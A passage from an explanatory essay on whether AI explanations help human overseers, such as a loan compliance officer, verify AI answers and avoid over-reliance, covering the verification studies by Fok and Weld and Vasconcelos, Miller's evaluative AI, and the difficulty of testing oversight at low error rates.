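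Fok and Weld argue that the results are so mixed because an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. Most explanations in these experiments describe what influenced the AI. For example, a highlighted phrase in a beer review may show why the AI considered the review positive, but to verify that answer, the person would still have to read the rest of the review, which may say that the beer was terrible.

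They compare a useful explanation to a certificate in computer science. Deciding whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match can take a very long search, but checking a finished colouring only requires looking at each border. Similarly, the AI can do the search and leave the person to check the answer. This could produce complementary performance even if the AI is less accurate than the person, because she can discard its bad answers and solve those cases herself.

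Fok and Weld reviewed 29 comparisons from earlier research. In five, the explanation let the person verify the AI's answer, and in all five the person and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not beat the better of the two. In the remaining three they did, but showing only the AI's answer and confidence had the same effect. However, Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations enabled verification, and they knew the results. Nearly all the failures also involved the same kind of explanation, one that shows which features mattered.

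*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), one of the five successes, is also the most direct test of the idea. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues ran five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. It was simulated, so the results don't depend on a particular generation of AI. Some people also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

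Highlighting the route reduced over-reliance only in the largest mazes, not in small or medium ones. In the largest mazes, finding the exit was hard but following a line was still fairly easy. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. In line with this, people over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In another test, the route changed colour after crossing a wall, and over-reliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw that version.

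The same team also gave people the route in words ("left, up, right, up"). These directions included every step, but people over-relied on the AI about as much as they did with no explanation. They could verify the answer, but doing so took too much work.

The other experiments mostly fit Fok and Weld's argument. Palod's participants couldn't verify the answers and did little better than guessing. In Chen's experiment, people couldn't learn from the AI's reasoning how much weight to give a rating that the AI had never seen. The sources in Kim's experiment helped people when the AI's answers were wrong. Bansal's experiment with book reviews fits less well, because the highlights seem to have helped people without letting them verify anything.

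### What this means for proofs

Software can check only the logic of a formal proof, so the officer still has to check the records and the rules. If reading a whole file takes her 20 minutes and checking the three facts behind a proof takes four, the proof saves her most of the work. If one of those facts is that the borrower is an affiliate, and she has to read a 40-page filing to confirm it, most of the saving disappears, though a link to the right sentence might restore it.

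How much a proof helps an overseer can also depend on which conclusion it supports. In the maze, one valid route proves that an exit works, but it takes more than one invalid route to prove that there is no way out. Similarly, the officer can quickly check that one cash deposit qualifies a loan for an exemption, but she has to consider every exemption to confirm that none applies. A proof that an exemption applies may therefore help her more than an equally long proof that none does.

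The written maze directions suggest a possible problem for CLARA. Like those directions, a natural-deduction proof lists steps in words, which the reader has to match to records and regulations. The online participants who scored poorly on proofs had a similar task. An officer might do better if the system highlighted the balance in the loan record and the owner's name in the filing, as the AI drew its route on the maze.

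For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider it less important that an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer than that it helps the overseer verify the answer. That standard suits a loan that exceeds a lending limit, but not a decision the law leaves to the bank, because then the officer has no correct answer to check against.

### Evidence without a recommendation

The computer scientist Tim Miller proposes "evaluative AI" in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). Such a system presents evidence for and against the options a person is considering and need not recommend one. If the officer suspected that a borrower was an affiliate, she could ask what evidence supports or contradicts this. She would decide which possibility to examine, and would have no recommendation to accept without thinking.

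One way to present such evidence is to give each item a weight, which is the base-2 logarithm of the item's probability if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose 60% of affiliates share an address with the bank's parent company and 15% of other borrowers do. A shared address is four times as likely for an affiliate, so its weight is log₂ 4 = +2. If 40% of affiliates and 80% of other borrowers have no directors in common with the parent, having none is half as likely for an affiliate, so its weight is −1.

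The total is +1, which doubles the odds that the borrower is an affiliate. If the odds were even before, the probability rises from 50% to 67%. Adding the weights is valid only if the two facts are unrelated among affiliates and among other borrowers. The officer can see whether each fact raises or lowers the odds, and she can give the address less weight if she knows that the building has 200 tenants.

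*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach. People using it made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people who got a recommendation or an explanation without a recommendation. But they also under-relied on the AI slightly more than people who got a recommendation. Miller is a co-author, so a replication by others would be useful. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a tool that applies the same approach to images of skin cancer, showing evidence for and against each possible diagnosis.

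Showing both sides isn't enough by itself. In Bansal's experiments, people who saw highlights for the two most likely answers did no better overall than people who saw them for only one. But the people who saw both sets of highlights also saw the AI's recommendation, and Palod's arguments for and against came with an answer too, so neither is a fair test of Miller's proposal.

A more serious objection is that weighing evidence takes time, and Miller accepts that recommendations may be better for making decisions at scale. A clerk with a minute per file can't consider several hypotheses. If the system is also much more accurate than the clerk, hiding its recommendation throws away useful information. The approach suits the compliance officer better, since she sees fewer files and often has to judge unclear cases.

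People may also dislike being made to think. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study of "cognitive forcing", such as making people wait before they see an explanation. The forcing reduced reliance on wrong predictions, but also on correct ones. A bank that asked officers only how satisfied they were might remove a feature that made them more careful.

### From online volunteers to trained operators

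Most of these experiments gave online volunteers tasks that researchers chose because anyone could do them. A compliance officer has more reason to check than these volunteers, but she may have hundreds of files waiting and so less time to do it. The results could therefore understate or overstate how much explanations help overseers like her.

Expertise doesn't guarantee good oversight. Chen and colleagues point out that experts might resist an AI because they are confident in their own knowledge, or might trust it more if it used the jargon of their field. The 2024 meta-analysis found that the type of participant made no significant difference, whereas the 2026 one found that crowdworkers gained less from AI than other people did. In the skin-lesion study, faulty AI advice misled even specialists.

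Language models complicate the measurements as well. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. A loan officer who accepts a ten-line memo with one wrong date has relied on the model appropriately for nine lines and too much for one. Studying real use is also difficult because, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* observes, records of conversations show what people say next but rarely what they believe or decide.

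The biggest difference between the experiments and real use may be how often the system is wrong. In the experiments, the AI was typically wrong in 16% to 50% of cases, so people had good reason to stay alert. A bank would be unlikely to use a system with that error rate. If its system is wrong 1% of the time, a clerk who reviews 480 files a day will see about five mistakes among 475 correct answers, and she may well stop looking for them.

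Testing an explanation under those conditions takes a lot of work. To detect a fall in over-reliance from 60% to 50% with the usual statistical standards, researchers need about 400 wrong outputs in each of two groups. At an error rate of 20%, that takes 4,000 files, or about eight days of one clerk's work. At 1%, it takes 80,000 files, or about 167 days. Researchers would actually need more files than this, because one clerk's decisions tend to resemble one another. A bank could spread the work over 20 clerks and finish in under two weeks, but a university team with a one-year grant would have much more trouble arranging this.
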